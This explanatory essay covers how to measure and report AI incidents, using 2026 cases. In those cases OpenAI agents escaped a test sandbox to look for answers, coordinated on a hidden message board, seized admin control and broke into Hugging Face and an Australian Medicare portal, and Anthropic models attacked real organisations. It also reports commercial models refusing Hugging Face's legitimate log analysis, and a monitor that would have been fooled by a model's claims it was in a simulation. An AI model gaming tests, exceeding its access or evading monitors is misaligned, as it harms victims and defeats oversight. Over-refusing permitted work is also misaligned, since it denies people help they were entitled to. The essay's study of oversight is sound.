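A developer has to find its models' failures in real use before it can learn from them. On 22 July 2026 Anthropic had not identified any case of its models breaking into a real organisation's systems during a test. Because it started looking, it had identified three by 24 July, and in August it found a fourth, which dated from January.

A low incident count may mean that the developer had few incidents, or that it has weak monitoring, logs that nobody searches, and victims who never noticed the harm. AI developers also control more of the recording process than most organisations do, because the same company runs the model, monitors it, keeps the transcripts and decides what to disclose. A customer who compares two developers by their disclosed incidents might choose the one that has never searched for any.

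Wei and Heim (2026) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. They use the word for any event that caused or could have caused harm, including near misses. A company might instead count only successful break-ins and leave out an agent that reached the internet without permission.

### How four cases came to light in 2026

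The victim was the first to disclose the best-known case. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company's own AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion. Hugging Face also told the police, but it didn't know which model was responsible.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use a model it could run on its own computers instead. Over-refusal can therefore weaken a feedback channel as well as annoy users.

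The agents belonged to OpenAI. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and had escaped from their isolated environment to look for the answers. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. This helped show that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

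OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents meant to work separately were exchanging information, and also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the board again, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service that hosted the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling this response did not know about the board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

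OpenAI had the information, but it hadn't reached the people who could have stopped the tests. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently but didn't determine why, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. From 23 July, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had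 managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

That search missed a group of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR to review, before the outside investigation began, and discovered the fourth incident. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

It also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but the result is reliable only if the first scan flagged the right transcripts and Claude recognised misbehaviour by other Claude models.

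In the fourth case in the table below, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for an internal test. Australian systems did not detect the access. OpenAI found it in August during a review of its models' behaviour and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

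Any organisation that receives incident reports needs someone to read the inbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox for security disclosures. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents released in November that show OpenAI had logged the activity by 12 August and that its email took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

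| Case | When it happened | When the developer identified it | When the developer told those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | Anthropic, 9 September |
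| Australian Medicare portal | June | By 12 August | 10 September | Prime Minister, 23 September |

*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence of access to patient records. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in October and described new safety measures.

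Other developers have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta also admitted its models had hacked real systems during testing. But these cases became known because particular people searched or spoke up, so they don't show which company has the most incidents.

Early accounts can also misclassify an incident. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it said it was no longer confident of this. Its researchers had edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Publishing early was still right, but anyone counting incidents by cause should expect to revise the categories.

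### Why news databases give no rate

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents drawn from news reports. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dated 20 July, describes the attack but doesn't identify OpenAI's models, because nobody had yet publicly connected them to it. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, although the break-ins it describes began in April and Anthropic disclosed them in July.

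A chart of entries by date would therefore put an April break-in in September. The second entry also combines break-ins at three organisations, so a count of entries would give one incident where Anthropic counted three. Correcting the dates and separating the events would still leave a database of only the incidents that attracted attention. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company or a government portal than a small firm that lost some files.

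A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of agent runs in which an incident could have happened. News reports seldom provide one. If a developer's entries double while its agents do five times as much work, its incident rate may have fallen, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how much the work and the press coverage changed.

Anthropic's first search found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 43 per million. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and four of the six bad runs came from the same faulty test. The search also missed some transcripts, so the rate is incomplete even for the tests.

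Wei and Heim consider incident databases a good first step towards understanding AI's risks, but note that they often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Most of the leading contributors to one prominent database come from civil society, not from the companies that hold the logs. Such databases are much more useful for finding out what kinds of failure can happen than for deciding whether failures are becoming more common.

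### What reporting laws cover

A legal duty to report can reveal incidents the press never hears about. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted such duties specifically for general-purpose AI. New York has since passed its own law, the RAISE Act. The table compares the main terms of the European and American laws as enacted.

| Law | Who must be told | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
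|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Set by each country |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
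| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations |

If a 15-day deadline had applied in Australia and had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to notify the government by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't cover incidents the company hasn't discovered because it hasn't looked for them.

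The definition of a reportable incident matters at least as much as the deadline. The EU's definition covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. California's narrower definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by someone stealing or altering its stored parameters. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

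The Hugging Face break-in caused no reported injuries, so probably only the clause on deception could apply, and lawyers could dispute whether it does. The Australian case would probably fall outside the definition. A fall in reports under California's law would therefore be weak evidence about unauthorised access of this kind.

Exemptions for testing need particular care. A broad one would have left out every case in the table of 2026 incidents, because they all happened during tests. Wei and Heim describe a similar gap in American data-breach laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

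Confidentiality can encourage fuller reports. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law but requires the state to publish anonymised summaries. The EU requires authorities to protect trade secrets. Too much secrecy would prevent other developers from learning about a weakness their own systems may share, so somebody has to publish the technical lesson even when the company stays anonymous.

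Reporting rules should also allow for mistakes in early reports. The EU lets a provider submit an incomplete report and add to it later. This suits AI incidents, which can take time to explain. Anthropic needed weeks to understand why its models had acted as they did. A developer that had to explain everything in its first report would have a reason to delay it.

### How to punish harm without punishing disclosure

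Wei and Heim divide the design of an incident reporting scheme into seven choices. The first is whether the scheme aims to teach people how to prevent future incidents or to hold somebody responsible for past ones. The others are who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards.

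Schemes that try to do both are rare in practice because the two aims usually call for different answers.

| Choice | To learn from incidents | To hold developers responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employees, users, researchers and companies | Mainly the developer |
| Who receives reports | A body that can't punish the reporter | A regulator |
| How close to harm | Hazards and near misses as well as harm | Mostly severe harm |
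| Is reporting compulsory? | Usually not | Yes |
| Who knows the reporter's identity | Nobody, or only the body receiving reports | The regulator, and sometimes the public |
| What happens next | Others learn about the hazard | Audits, orders or penalties |

Different types of incident may need different reporting rules. Sharing details of a security weakness can help attackers, whereas sharing details of a safety hazard mainly helps people avoid it. Violations of people's rights may need a separate form, because most safety reporting schemes have nowhere to record them.

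Compulsory reporting can change companies' behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research finding that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. But companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records. A developer that stopped saving transcripts would have less to report but couldn't search them later, an example of channel loss.

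A voluntary scheme might not attract the AI developers with the most to report. Aviation's confidential reporting works well, but when American railways copied it, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and their employees mostly lack the unions that help run some aviation schemes.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting anyone report lesser ones voluntarily. They warn that broad or vague duties can discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the regulator with poor reports. A law therefore needs to specify which events count, what information to send, who must send it and by when, who will see it, and what penalties and protections apply.

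Their proposal is sensible, but it would have left reporting of the Australian case voluntary unless the short list included unauthorised access to other people's systems. The list should probably include such access, because the victim may not know about it and can't fix the weakness until somebody tells them. Near misses that stay inside the developer's own test environment are better suited to voluntary reports.

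The response to the Australian case shows how hard it is to keep learning and punishment separate. The government set up a taskforce that will consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime. The government has good reason to investigate, since an agent entered its systems and OpenAI waited about a month to tell it. But OpenAI found the incident by searching its own records, and another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search.

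One solution is to punish late notice and concealment more heavily than the incident itself, and to reduce penalties for developers that search for incidents and report them promptly. Victims should still receive compensation, and developers should still be responsible for harm that investigators can prove from other evidence. The protection would cover the act of reporting, as similar protection does for pilots.

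Regulators also need incentives to receive reports. Wei and Heim note that an agency may avoid asking for them if a high number would make it look ineffective. It would help if the agency collecting near-miss reports didn't also have to show that incidents are falling.

### A worked incident rate

A developer can estimate how many incidents its automatic monitor misses if it also collects independent reports from customers, victims and researchers. In this invented example, its agents complete 10 million runs in each of two quarters.

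| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 100 | 30 |
| Reported by outsiders | 30 | 24 |
| On both lists | 25 | 6 |
| Separate incidents known | 105 | 48 |
| Estimated total | 120 | 120 |
| Estimated rate per million runs | 12 | 12 |
| Monitor's estimated catch rate | 83% | 25% |

Capture-recapture estimates 120 incidents in both quarters (100 × 30 / 25 and 30 × 24 / 6), even though the monitor's count fell by 70%. The monitor caught 25 of the 30 incidents that outsiders reported in the first quarter, but only 6 of 24 in the second, perhaps because the developer had released a model whose reasoning text revealed less.

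The second estimate is imprecise because only six incidents appear on both lists. A rough 95% range is 75 to 240, so the true number could have fallen by more than a third or doubled. The drop in the catch rate is more certain because the 95% ranges for the two quarters, 66–93% in the first and 12–45% in the second, don't overlap. If there were 120 incidents in the first quarter, a real fall of 70% would have left 36, fewer than the 48 the developer already knows about.

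These estimates assume that the two lists are independent, which is doubtful here. Blatant incidents are easier for both the monitor and customers to notice, and a developer may tell its customers about incidents the monitor has caught, which leads them to file reports. Both effects make the estimated totals too small. If being on one list tripled the odds of being on the other, the totals would be 150 and 264, so incidents would have risen by about three-quarters.

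A monitor that blocks harmful actions has the opposite effect. It may stop an incident before any outsider can notice it, which makes the estimated total too large. If the developer switched on blocking in the second quarter, and blocking cut the odds of an outside report by 75%, the second total would be about 66, and incidents would have fallen by 45%. The developer therefore needs to know what changed between the quarters before it can trust the comparison.

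Some incidents have almost no chance of reaching either list. Anthropic tested several monitors on its own incidents and found that one kind, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. If the victim also fails to notice such an attack, the estimate will leave it out.

A developer can check its monitor's catch rate without relying on outsiders by mixing staged incidents into the transcripts the monitor reads. If it adds 40 and the monitor catches 10, the catch rate is about 25%, and the 30 real incidents the monitor caught suggest a total of 30 / 0.25 = 120. With only 40 staged incidents, the total could still be from about 75 to 210, but two different methods would now support the same conclusion.

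Suppose instead that the monitor catches 33 of the 40 seeds. That would imply a total of only 36 incidents, which can't be right because the developer knows of 48. The seeds are probably easier to catch than real incidents. They should therefore include difficult cases, such as a transcript in which the model insists that its target is simulated. Somebody outside the monitoring team should write the seeds.

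Reading random runs is the simplest check in principle, but it takes a lot of reading when incidents are rare. By the rule of three, it takes 3 / 0.000012 = 250,000 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 12 per million. At five minutes a run, ten people would need about a year to read them.

Measuring the rate takes far more reading than setting an upper limit on it. To find about 100 incidents, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, reviewers would have to read more than 8 million of the 10 million runs. AI reviewers could do this much faster, but they may miss the same incidents as the monitor. A practical compromise is to have people read all the most suspicious runs and a random sample of the rest, including runs that the first scan rejected.

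### What to publish beside the count

Readers need enough information to tell a fall in incidents from a fall in detection. Issues in Science and Technology recommends publishing several measures that constrain one another, since a single score can hide a decline in one area behind an improvement in another. For an incident count, the most useful companions are these:

- The number of agent runs, and the share that the monitor covered. An incident rate for monitored runs doesn't apply to runs nobody monitored.
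- The monitor's results on seeded cases, with the number of seeds and who wrote them.
- How many incidents came from the monitor, from employees and from outsiders, and how many appeared on more than one list.
- Near misses and serious harm as separate counts, so that a campaign to encourage near-miss reports doesn't look like a rise in harm.
- The dates when each incident happened, when somebody first noticed it, when the developer confirmed it and when it told those affected.
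- Any change in the monitor, the model, the definition of an incident or the records the developer keeps.

The dates recorded for each incident should include the first warning, because a developer can make its response look faster by waiting to call something an incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim one day after the alert of 19 July, but the first known warning about the agents' behaviour came almost two months before that alert.

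In the worked example, the developer could publish a short statement for the second quarter: "Our monitor caught 30 incidents in 10 million runs, down from 100. Outsiders reported 24, including six that the monitor had also caught. The monitor also caught 10 of 40 staged incidents. We estimate that between 75 and 240 incidents occurred, and we can't tell whether the true number has fallen."

A developer that publishes this will look worse than one that publishes only the 30. Customers and regulators can reduce that disadvantage by asking every developer for the same figures and treating a missing catch rate as a reason to investigate. But they should be careful about setting a target for the catch rate, because the simplest way to meet it would be to plant seeds that are easier to catch.
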